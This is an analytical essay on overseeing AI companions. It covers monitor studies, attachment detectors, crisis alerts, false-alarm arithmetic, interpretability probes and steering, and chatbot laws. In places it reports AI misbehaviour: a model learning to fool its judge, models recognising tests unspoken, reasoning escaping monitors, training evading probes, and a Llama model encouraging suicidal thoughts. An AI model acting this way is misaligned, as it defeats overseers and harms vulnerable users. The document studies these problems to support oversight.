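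The result for weak wardens counts against premise 2. It looks much more hopeful than the scaling laws for oversight, under which a wider capability gap steadily favours the stronger side. This is probably because the opponents in the games behind those scaling laws were trying to beat the overseer, while nobody told the manipulating models in the warden study that a second reader was present. A companion penalised in training whenever a monitor objected might learn to avoid objections without changing its aims, much as the model in Kenton and colleagues' experiment learned to fool its judge.

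The participants also had no prior relationship with the AI, and their conversations lasted about ten messages. The researchers knew which choice was better, and the warden could often point to evidence for it, such as a fund's payoffs. A warden would have no payoffs to cite if a man were deciding whether to forgive his brother. A woman who has loved her AI companion for a year might also resent the warden's notes, or tell the companion about them and accept its explanation.

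### Warnings that change decisions but not judgement

A second experiment suggests that warnings can protect people without improving their judgment. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), 150 people used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to steer them at ten points. For some participants, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked when a second model detected steering.

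When participants could simply dismiss the warning, they followed 53.7% of the steered suggestions, compared with 71.7% in the group with no help. Requiring a written reply to each warning seemed to work less well (63.0%), but this group didn't differ significantly from either of the others. Teaching people about manipulation beforehand had no significant effect on their choices.

Participants could also flag any message they found manipulative, but 80% never flagged a steering message. The dog didn't significantly change this or how aware people said they were afterwards. Flattery was especially hard to notice. Participants flagged 4% of the flattering messages and accepted 77% of the suggestions that came with them.

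The study had about 30 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement in awareness. But if the pattern holds, a monitor supplies a judgement that the user lacks, and once she switches it off, she is no better protected than before. Restoring her own judgement would probably take something slower, such as time away from the companion or regular talks with a person who disagrees with it.

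### Detecting one-sided attachment

A monitor for a companion app would have to detect attachment as well as bad advice. The classifiers Adler ran on Brooks's conversations flagged most of ChatGPT's messages in one sample, but in most relationships the signs are much less obvious.

Rath, Armstrong and Gorman (2025), in *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots*, tried to detect one-sided attachment, which researchers call a parasocial relationship. They had Claude write 30 conversations of 20 messages each. After every message, Claude also read the conversation so far and judged five times whether it showed such an attachment. The researchers compared three rules for raising an alarm:

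| Votes needed for an alarm | Attachment (10 conversations) | Flattery without attachment (10) | Neither (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 10 flagged | 0 | 0 |
| At least three | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| At least one | 10 | 9 | 3 |

The strict rule worked perfectly here. Strictness is valuable because a monitor that checks every message has many chances to be wrong. Twenty messages with five votes each make 100 votes. If each vote had an independent 1% chance of being a false positive, a harmless conversation would have a 63% chance of at least one false positive.

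However, the attachments were probably much too easy to spot. The detector caught them after 2.2 messages on average, and one invented user began by telling the chatbot that it was the only source he trusted. A real user may take months to reach that point and may never say so. Claude both wrote and judged the conversations, so the detector may also have recognised Claude's own idea of attachment. The method needs about ten times as much text processing as an ordinary chatbot, which would make it expensive to run.

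*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding any that consisted only of role play. It listed 14 behaviours relevant to emotional overreliance, such as letting the AI decide whether one's reaction to a quarrel is justified. Human coders found at least one of these behaviours in 63.2% of the conversations, and harm linked to the AI, most often negative emotions or dependency, in 10.5%. On their own, signs of overreliance are therefore a poor indicator of harm.

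Automated detectors met the researchers' standard for 12 of the 14 behaviours. They missed every case of the other two: returning compulsively and telling the AI that there was no need to talk to anyone else. These may be among the most worrying signs, but the coders found only six instances of them. In the test sets, 20% of messages showed the behaviour being tested for, whereas in the full data even the most common behaviour appeared in fewer than 5% of users' messages. Nguyen and colleagues warn that their precision figures don't apply at such low rates.

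The most common behaviour was sharing details of one's private life. Sharma and colleagues gave their classifier nearly the opposite instruction, telling it not to count even deep disclosure as attachment unless the user also depended emotionally on Claude or spoke of a relationship. A monitor built on the first list could flag nearly everyone who uses AI in an intimate setting, while one built on Sharma and colleagues' instruction could miss a person who depends on the AI but never says so.

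Patterns across many messages may be more useful than any single sign of overreliance. Five of the donated conversations contained 61% of the messages that showed such signs. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that products respond in stages when signs recur and combine. Such a product would not intervene just because a user once asked a chatbot about its day.

### Banners, parental alerts and trusted contacts

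Providers already monitor private conversations on a large scale, mainly for signs that a user is in danger:

| Measure | What triggers it | Who hears |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis banner on Claude.ai | A classifier detects possible suicidal thoughts | The user, who sees where to get help |
| ChatGPT's Trusted Contact | Software and then human reviewers find a serious risk of self-harm | An adult the user has chosen |
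| ChatGPT's parental notifications | Software and then human reviewers find signs of acute distress | A parent who has linked accounts |
| Meta AI's parental alerts | Software and then human reviewers find signs of suicide risk or self-harm | A parent who uses supervision tools |

Anthropic designed its classifier to react to fiction about suicide as well, and the company also shows the banner to people who want to help someone else. In December 2025, it reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of its longer test scenarios about suicide and self-harm. That figure measures Claude's replies, and the announcement gives no error rate for the classifier.

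OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains how an alert reaches someone outside the conversation. The user nominates one adult, who must accept within a week. If software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team then reviews the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If the team agrees that the concern is serious, the contact learns that self-harm came up in a worrying way but does not receive a transcript.

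This divides an overseer's work among several parties. The software monitors the text, and the friend can visit the user but knows little about what happened. If the user has signed up, the two together come closer to meeting Sterz and colleagues' conditions than either does alone.

Many users may not know that ChatGPT lets them name a contact in case of a crisis. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that the reporter, her editor and several other users had never seen the feature mentioned. A colleague who opened a new account wasn't told about it, and when she asked, ChatGPT's voice mode first suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers. The psychologist Jennifer Lockman said that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others, which makes them less likely to name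 a contact. The feature seems more likely to help a member of a support group who sets it up on a good day.

Parents have to opt in too, but the teenager's consent matters less. Meta says in its July 2026 press release, *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress*, that staff will review every flagged chat and alert the parent if the teenager's intent is ambiguous. The company accepts that some alerts will be unnecessary. Bell (2026) reported in *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content* that in October Meta extended its parental alerts to searches on Facebook.

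Danger can also emerge over several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that carry earlier warning signs into later chats for a limited time. In OpenAI's tests, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases that spread over several conversations. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score leaves room for errors, and a mistaken note about someone's state of mind could affect how ChatGPT responds to them in later chats.

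These measures look for a crisis in what the user writes. A man who believes he has made a world-changing discovery, as Brooks did, might never trigger an alert if he doesn't mention harming himself or anyone else. A woman whose AI companion is slowly turning her against her friends wouldn't trigger one either. OpenAI tests how its models respond to emotional reliance, but Trusted Contact covers only self-harm.

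### How rare harms produce false alarms

Extending alerts to attachment would be difficult because severe attachment is rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show signs of heightened attachment in a given week, which would be about 1,500 of every million users monitored. If a monitor caught 90% of these users and wrongly flagged 1% of the other 998,500, it would produce about 1,350 correct alerts and 9,985 false ones.

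It then raises 1,350 correct alarms and 9,985 false ones, so only 12% of its alarms are right. In general, if p is the share of users who have the problem, s the share of those whom the monitor catches, and f the share of other users whom it wrongly flags, the share of correct alarms is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

| Assumptions | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.15%, s = 90%, f = 1% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
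| The same, but f = 0.1% | 1,350 | about 1,000 | 57% |
| The same, but p = 10% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |

The last row uses the same monitor as the first, but in a population where attachment is much more common, such as people who have already asked for help with it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) makes the same point about tests for rare diseases, and says the company has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of unsafe conversations.

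Human reviewers can remove many false alarms. If they upheld 80% of the correct alarms and dismissed 90% of the false ones, 1,080 correct and about 1,000 false alarms would remain, but the system would miss 420 of the 1,500 attached users instead of 150. With 800 million users rather than one million, the reviewers would have about nine million cases to read every week. They may also be less accurate than this. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge ChatGPT's replies to people in distress, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Deciding whether a stranger is too attached to a chatbot is a different task, but it doesn't seem easier.

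False alarms also accumulate. Someone with no problem who has a 1% chance of a false alarm each week has a 41% chance of at least one in a year, if the weeks are independent. But the alarms would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as a novelist who writes love scenes with a chatbot.

The harm from false alarms depends on what an alarm does. Showing 9,985 people an unnecessary suggestion to call a friend takes a few seconds of each person's time. Telling 9,985 families that a relative has an unhealthy attachment to a machine could cause quarrels and shame, and some relatives would stop taking the alerts seriously. For attachment, it makes sense to start with a private note to the user and involve other people only when the evidence is much stronger. Meta's decision to alert parents in ambiguous cases is easier to defend for suicide risk, because a missed case may mean a death.

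### Privacy and what people stop saying

Monitoring a private conversation makes it less private, even when the monitor is there to protect someone. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a survey in which 82% of respondents considered conversations with chatbots sensitive or highly sensitive. Some people who tell AI what they hide from everyone else would presumably say less if they thought a reviewer might read it or their mother might get a text about it.

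Users who lose trust in a monitored conversation may stop writing about suicide, which would also weaken the monitor. A monitor that can catch 90% of people in danger when they write freely catches only 60% if a third of them stop writing about it. Those who stop may lose the only place where they talked about suicide, or move to an app that nobody monitors. How many people would stop has to be measured, and the number may depend on whether the response is a banner or a call to the family.

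Teenagers are most at risk when an alert goes to the wrong person. For most of them, a parent who learns of the danger is probably the best help available. But if a boy confides that he wants to die because of what his father does to him, the alert needs to go to someone else. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that parents never see the conversations and receive only what they need to support the teenager's safety. This protects some secrets, but a violent father still learns from the alert that his son has been talking.

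A monitor that runs on the user's own device would avoid much of the problem, because the text needn't go to another company. The good results with small wardens suggest that this is technically feasible, though Poonsiriwong and colleagues ran their classifier on a server. But a private monitor can't call for help without the user's permission, and she can delete it when it annoys her. She could ask her sister to hold the password needed to remove it. This would work best if she arranged it before becoming attached to the AI, just as she might name a trusted contact while she is well.

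### Whom the monitor serves and who checks it

A warden monitors the AI on the user's behalf, whereas providers' systems mostly monitor the user, and not only for the user's benefit. OpenAI's reviewers can ban people who appear to be planning violence, and the company tells the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others. If a man tells ChatGPT that he is going to kill his brother, this system rightly protects the brother, but the man can't then assume that it serves only his interests.

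Providers also have a commercial reason not to look too closely for attachment, since attached users come back. An independent monitor avoids this conflict of interest but may have others. A firm that sells protection against manipulative companions benefits if its customers stay worried, and a monitor trained on users' approval could become as flattering as the companion.

Monitors can influence people too. Participants rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5, although some of its warnings were wrong. A trusted adviser that sends private notes about everyone else in the conversation has considerable power over a lonely person. The monitor may also have the same blind spots as the companion, and Mahran's theory implies that adding it would then reveal nothing new.

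A monitor is easier to check than an AI companion. Its job is narrower, and an inspector can test it on conversations where the right answer is known, then publish how often it misses harm and how often it raises false alarms. The test is only as good as its examples, though, and emotional attachment in invented conversations can be much too easy to detect.

Finding out what a monitor misses in real use is harder. In the first row of the base-rate example, it misses 150 attached users among the nearly 989,000 it doesn't flag. An auditor sampling unflagged users at random would have to read the conversations of about 6,600 people to find one of them. The auditor would be reading the most private thoughts of people who nearly all have nothing wrong, to check a system meant to protect somebody else. Donated conversations avoid this intrusion, but the people it is most important to find may be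 the least willing to donate.

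## Reading the system's internal workings

A woman tells her AI companion that she is going to bed, and it replies that it will miss her. A conversation monitor can detect the affection in the reply, but not whether the companion would have written the same thing to someone with a busy social life, or whether the reply depended on signs that she is lonely and might stay up longer. That difference lies in the computation that produced the reply, which interpretability researchers study. If they could read that computation well enough, the woman's own judgement of what the companion tells her would matter much less.

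*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that screens job applicants. A reader can see that a résumé mentions the applicant's gender, but not whether the program's score depends on it. A tester could find out by swapping the gender and comparing the scores. That test is hard to run on a year of conversations with a lonely woman, because the tester would have to rewrite them so that she isn't lonely.

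### Probes and feature dictionaries

A language model processes text by turning each word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates over many layers. Anyone with the model's files can record or alter these numbers.

A probe is a small program that estimates from the activations whether some property is present. To build one for flattery, researchers gather replies that people have labelled as flattering or honest, record the model's activations for each, fit a formula that separates the two groups, and test it on new replies. A probe detects only what its builders chose to look for. Mahran's proofs also imply that a model may be able to distinguish between two users even when a probe gives identical readings for both.

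With a feature dictionary, researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for. They turned to dictionaries because single neurons, the small units that do a network's computing, seemed too muddled to interpret. For example, Anthropic (2023) pointed to a neuron in an image-recognition model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. To build a dictionary, researchers train a second network to rebuild the first network's activations from a very large set of patterns, called features, using only a few at a time. They then read the passages in which each feature is strongest and name it, for example "farewells" or "praise for the user".

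The names researchers give to what they find inside a model can mislead. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found activity in its brain that seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that probes and dictionaries can likewise produce plausible explanations of untrained networks, whose weights are random. A probe for loneliness should at least do much better on the real model than on an untrained one before anyone relies on it.

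A newer method translates a model's activations into ordinary sentences. A paper in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports that these translations revealed when a model had recognised that it was being tested but had not said so. They also helped AI auditors find out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did. But Fel and colleagues caution that when one model describes another's internal state, the description may reflect what the describing model already knows.

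### A direction for sycophancy

Researchers can also use activations to change what a model does. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) extracted a direction for sycophancy from about 2,000 pairs of answers to survey questions, many of them about politics.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose the flattering answers average (4, 3) and the honest ones average (1, −1). Subtracting the honest average from the flattering one gives (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by 5 gives v = (0.6, 0.8), a direction of length 1. To score a new reply, the researchers multiply each of its numbers by the matching number in v and add the results. The flattering average scores 4.8 and the honest average −0.2. A reply at (3, 2.5) scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 3.8, much closer to the flattering average.

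To steer the model, they add a multiple of the same direction to its activations h while it is writing:

h′ = h + αv.

With α = −4, the reply at (3, 2.5) moves to (0.6, −0.7) and its score falls to −0.2, the same as the average honest answer. The model then continues from the altered numbers. A lower score doesn't guarantee a more honest reply, so researchers also have to check the model's behaviour. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), for example, compares such scores with what a model does, including how much money it shares in a simple game.

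In 2025, Anthropic researchers introduced persona vectors, which are directions of this kind for character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method starts from a plain-language description of a trait. The model answers questions with and without displaying the trait, and the vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of answers. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the Anthropic team found vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up). Adding a vector brought out the trait, and subtracting it suppressed the trait. Before releasing a new version of its model, a provider could use the sycophancy vector to check whether a round of training on users' approval had made the model more sycophantic.

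In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to three larger models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and produce 1,200 replies in each. The roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the helpful assistant that companies train their models to be. The researchers could then measure how far a model moved from that character during a conversation.

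The models stayed close to their default assistant persona in conversations about programming, but drifted from it when users were emotionally vulnerable or asked about the model's own nature. In one case, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model drifted steadily while talking to a simulated user in distress, and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. When the researchers capped the activations, changing them only if they left the normal range, harmful replies became less frequent and the models' abilities did not suffer.

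These results suggest that models are least stable in the kinds of conversation common in intimate settings. They also suggest a remedy, though real people in distress may not behave like simulated ones. The remedy suits a general chatbot better than a companion app. A company that sells a companion character, such as a jealous boyfriend, has deliberately moved the model away from the assistant, so the company would have to find another character to treat as normal.

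Developers can also use such directions in training. Fel and colleagues distinguish between detecting that an answer agrees with the user and preferring the answer for that reason. They penalised only the preference, which reduced sycophancy in models of 7 to 32 billion parameters without loss of general ability.

However, training a model against a detector can make the detector unreliable. In the two-number example, a reply at (−4, 3) scores zero. If training penalised high scores, the model might start to represent flattery in that direction instead, and the old probe would miss it. Fel and colleagues observed this kind of drift, as well as cases where the concept survived in a pattern too complicated for a simple probe. In most of their experiments, a newly fitted probe could still detect the concept. A provider that trains this way therefore needs to keep refitting its probes, because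 an old probe's failure to detect flattery is poor evidence that the flattery has gone.

### A trial of relationship-seeking

The work so far concerns what models do. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, used steering to study how a model's behaviour affects people. They trained a vector on pairs of replies to the same message. One reply was relationship-seeking, with humour, simulated emotion or interest in the user, and the other was formal and distant. They applied the vector to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at five strengths, from −1 (most distant) to +1 (most relationship-seeking), with 0 leaving the model unchanged.

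A written instruction to be warm or cold would have been simpler, but users can get a model to stop following it. When simulated users asked the model to change its manner, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model hardly changed.

The main trial assigned 2,028 British adults at random to one of the five strengths. They talked to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal matters, and the other half discussed government policy. The model had a memory of earlier sessions for half of the participants. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions a month later. The table compares the two relationship-seeking strengths with the two distant ones in the four-week trial.

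| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 points out of 100 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (could be chance) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health, including loneliness | +0.04 (could be chance) |

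Relationship-seeking models were 11 points more engaging than distant ones in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Over the same weeks, participants grew sadder about parting from the AI, even as they felt less understood. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to it. Memory made little difference to these results.

A month of such conversations didn't make people measurably happier or less lonely, whichever model they had. Those who discussed emotional matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy. The emotional conversations may have failed to help rather than caused harm, because the policy group seems to have improved a little compared with the single-session group, while the emotional group stayed the same. But Kirk and colleagues didn't assign people to the two trials at random, so the comparison with the single-session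 group is weak.

The vector also made the model more sycophantic. On a standard test, sycophancy rose from 37% to 89% as the vector's strength increased from −1.5 to +1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. Some of the attachment may therefore be a response to flattery rather than warmth. The distinction hardly matters for a provider, since a warmer model is apparently likely to flatter users more too.

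The most useful result for oversight is that attachment peaked at a relationship-seeking strength of 0.5 and was lower at 1, where people seem to have found the model overeager. The researchers knew exactly how they had changed the model's internals, but they still needed four weeks and about two thousand people to learn how the change affected users.

### Whether larger models are easier to read

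Methods that work on a 70-billion-parameter model may fail on later ones. Dario Amodei argued in 2025 that interpretability is in a race with model capability, and that researchers need to be able to read models before they become very powerful. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives another reason for urgency: the easiest way to follow a model's thinking is becoming less reliable.

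Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. A monitor can search these steps for signs of deception without access to the model's activations. But the model may leave out something that affected its answer. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The translated activations that showed unspoken awareness of a test are further evidence that written reasoning can be incomplete. These findings don't show how often written reasoning misleads in ordinary use. An AI companion may also produce little reasoning to monitor, because it hardly needs intermediate steps to write that it will miss someone.

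The evidence about activations is more encouraging, or at least more disputed. Fel and colleagues cite evidence that larger models represent abstract concepts in forms that are easier to read. Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), arguing that researchers had been wrong to give up on single neurons. On this account, the neuron that responded to cats and cars was detecting a V shape found in both (*Media Monitor*, 2026, summarising MIT Technology Review).

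Cammarata estimates that in one 32-billion-parameter language model, about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related functions. Neurons that look muddled have often just spread to related ideas as they developed, like one that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself".

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, but other results support parts of it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that neurons divide up a model's computation as sparsely as feature dictionaries do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given only a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95%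 accuracy. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic's fellowship programme studied neurons' contributions to a model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

The sceptics doubt that this amounts to understanding. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons a model needs for each word or part of a word to keep its predictions almost unchanged. Across 23 open models, larger ones generally needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger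 number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

Each neuron may have a clear function even though every word a model produces depends on more and more of them. Someone checking one neuron a second would need more than three days for a single word from the largest Gemma model. AI agents could do this much faster, but somebody would then have to check the agents.

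Two leading teams have become less ambitious. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models, and Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic. Overseeing a companion may not require a complete account of its model, since a probe for sycophancy can be useful even when most of the model is not understood. The practical tests are modestly encouraging. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons could steer models about as well as trained methods, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also found that most methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seemed to hide it instead. A provider that says it has removed a companion's possessiveness may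 also have only hidden it.

### The model's tendencies and the person's life

Internal readings help show what a model is disposed to do, but much of the evidence about how a relationship with it affects the user is outside the model. Suppose excellent readings show that a companion rarely flatters and that its replies at bedtime don't depend on how lonely the user seems. A woman who uses it may still have stopped seeing her brother, because an honest and pleasant companion is easier company than he is.

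People in the trial by Kirk and colleagues responded differently to the same models. About 45% came to like the AI more and feel sadder at parting from it, while 18% declined on both measures. Another 14% liked it more without becoming sadder to leave. The remaining 23% liked it less but became sadder to leave, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of dependency. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking model instead of a distant one, about one more showed this pattern, and reading the model's internal workings could not have identified that person in advance.

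A model forms some representation of its user, and a probe might read it. But that representation comes from what the user types. If she writes cheerfully while she is miserable, a probe could accurately show that the model represents her as cheerful.

To learn how the relationship is affecting her, an overseer would still have to compare her life now with her life before the relationship, and allow for other changes in those months, such as a new job or a bereavement. The overseer also can't tell from activations whether seeing less of her brother is a loss.

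An overseer could still use readings to decide where to look. If a provider found that an update had made its companion's farewells depend on signs of loneliness in the user, it could ask lonely users about their sleep that month instead of waiting for complaints. It could also withdraw the update before learning whether anyone had been harmed.

### Who could take the readings

For a closed model such as Claude or ChatGPT, only the provider and anyone it gives access can see the activations. Outsiders can do much more with models whose files are public. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* page offers ready-made tools for reading 36 models, the largest a 70-billion-parameter Llama. But *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that outsiders can't tell whether the recent results on neurons apply to companies' private models, though at least some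 of the results probably do. If the maker of a companion app has further trained a public model, outsiders can study the original but not the version users talk to.

An independent auditor with access to the private model could test its general tendencies on invented conversations, without reading anyone's messages. To take readings from a real relationship, the auditor would have to run the woman's own words through the model. The provider could instead share only monthly scores, but a score for loneliness or dependence is also sensitive. Character.AI included its risk scores for users in the material it offered for sale.

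The company that takes the readings can also use them for its own purposes. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as their Llama model at a strength of 0.28, not far below the 0.5 at which attachment peaked. A company with the same vector could find the strength at which its own customers become most attached and set its companion to that strength, and the customers could not see the setting.

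## Limits on what AI may do in people's private lives

Bounded deployment relies on limits that outsiders can check without access to the model, such as requiring a companion to stop at midnight, so that less depends on anyone being able to judge whether the system is good for its user. Outsiders would need that access to tell whether a company has set its companion to the strength at which people become most attached.

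Suppose N people use a companion, each has a probability p of serious harm in a year, and the harm costs each victim L. The expected harm is

N × p × L.

Verification, monitoring and interpretability are ways to estimate or lower p. If a system is too capable for anyone to evaluate, p could be almost anything, but a limit on what the system may do can still reduce N or L. A companion that can spend at most £50 a month of its user's money can't spend more than £600 a year, however capable it is.

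Emotional harm can't be capped in the same way. An AI companion limited to ten minutes of conversation a day could still say something in that time that ends a marriage. Bounds are therefore a much better answer to premise 5 for some risks than for others.

### Seven kinds of bound

| Bound | What it restricts | Example | Part of the risk it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Who may use the system | No romantic characters for under-18s | Harm to people least able to judge it or leave |
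| Role | What the system may be to someone | It may book therapy but not give it | Reliance on it for work it isn't fit to do |
| Time | How long, how often or at what hours | It stops at midnight | Lost sleep and less time with other people |
| Memory | What it keeps between conversations | It forgets disclosures after a week | Tailored influence, and exposure if the data leaks |
| Capability | Which abilities it may use | It writes at human speed and length | Its advantage in persuasion |
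| Authority | What it can do outside the conversation | It can't send messages or spend money | Direct damage, and control over outside evidence |
| Exit | How a user leaves | It closes at once when asked | Pressure to stay |

An inspector with an ordinary user account can check most limits on how long people use a chatbot and how easily they can leave, without knowing anything about the model. Limits on the chatbot's role are harder to enforce, because a conversation that starts with a recipe can move on to a divorce.

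The best evidence for limiting AI capabilities comes from persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which AI lost its lead over coached debaters when the researchers made it respond at human speed and length. A regulator could require the same of AI companions, but these limits might matter less in private life, where even a short message can greatly affect someone in love.

Limits on what an AI remembers probably protect privacy better than they prevent attachment. In the trials by Akbulut and colleagues and by Kirk and colleagues, memory made little difference to how attached people became. These limits also have a drawback, because a system that stores nothing between conversations can't detect that someone has sounded more hopeless each week.

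### California's two laws

California's SB 243 has applied since 1 January 2026, according to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025). The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the text of the law, covers AI systems that give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. A general assistant such as ChatGPT probably qualifies, even if its maker never meant it to be a companion, because the definition depends on what a system can do. The law exempts simple voice assistants, game characters that can't discuss anything outside the game, and bots that businesses use only for tasks such as customer service. A talking toy that remembers a child and invites affection doesn't seem to fit any of these exemptions.

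Operators must disclose that a chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person could think it was. They must also publish a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referring users who express thoughts of either to a crisis service. When an operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

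SB 243 gives adults little beyond disclosure and the suicide procedure. Its rules for minors apply only if the operator knows the user's age, so companies have some reason to avoid learning it.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a stricter law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him tips. From July 2027, operators must assess the risks to minors before they release a new or substantially modified companion, according to the bill summary published by CalMatters (2026). They must also submit to independent audits, and the state's attorney general can obtain an audit report for cause. The law deletes SB 243's rules for known minors, but those rules should still apply in December 2026 because California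 statutes normally take effect the following January.

Several of the new limits are defaults that only a parent can change. California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, a press release from the bill's authors, lists turning notifications off and limiting time and lasting memory. Operators will no longer be able to avoid the question of a user's age, because the device or app store will send them the user's age bracket. They will also be liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against romantic role play, excessive praise, and manipulation that encourages reliance and isolates a child from friends and family.

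The law therefore combines limits that anyone can check with limits that require judgement. A parent can see whether an AI companion sends notifications, but someone has to decide how much praise is excessive. An auditor who can compare thousands of replies is at least better placed to decide that than a lonely 14-year-old user.

### Illinois and AI therapy

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since 1 August 2025, forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

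A therapist may use AI to schedule appointments, keep records or look for trends in anonymised data. If a session is recorded or transcribed, the therapist must first tell the client in writing how she will use AI and get the client's consent. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent. The therapist must review and approve any treatment plan that AI drafts. She may not let AI detect a client's emotions, make therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients, which includes comforting someone in distress.

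The act appears to forbid a therapist from having a client practise difficult conversations with a chatbot between sessions, even if she promises to read every transcript. Yet the same client can probably confide in ChatGPT with nobody reading, as long as no one offers it as therapy. The act exempts self-help materials that don't purport to be therapy, and its definition of therapeutic communication covers only clinical or professional settings. It should keep companies from selling an unlicensed "AI therapist", which is worthwhile, but it may leave some people with less oversight than a supervised chatbot would have given them.

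### China's rules on human-like services

China regulates the relationships that both adults and children form with AI. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares a draft of the Chinese rules with the laws of New York and California. According to the paper, the American approach leaves the relationship to the user's choice and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, while the Chinese approach assumes that users are vulnerable.

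The Chinese measures took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools without such interaction. Providers may not cater to users so much that they induce dependence and damage real relationships. They also may not make replacing social contact a goal of the service.

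The measures include nearly every kind of bound:

- **User.** Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for other human-like services.
- **Time.** After every two hours of continuous use, the service must remind the user to watch the time.
- **Memory.** Users can copy or delete their chat history, and providers need separate consent to train models on sensitive disclosures.
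- **Exit.** The service must stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and may not prolong the conversation to keep them.

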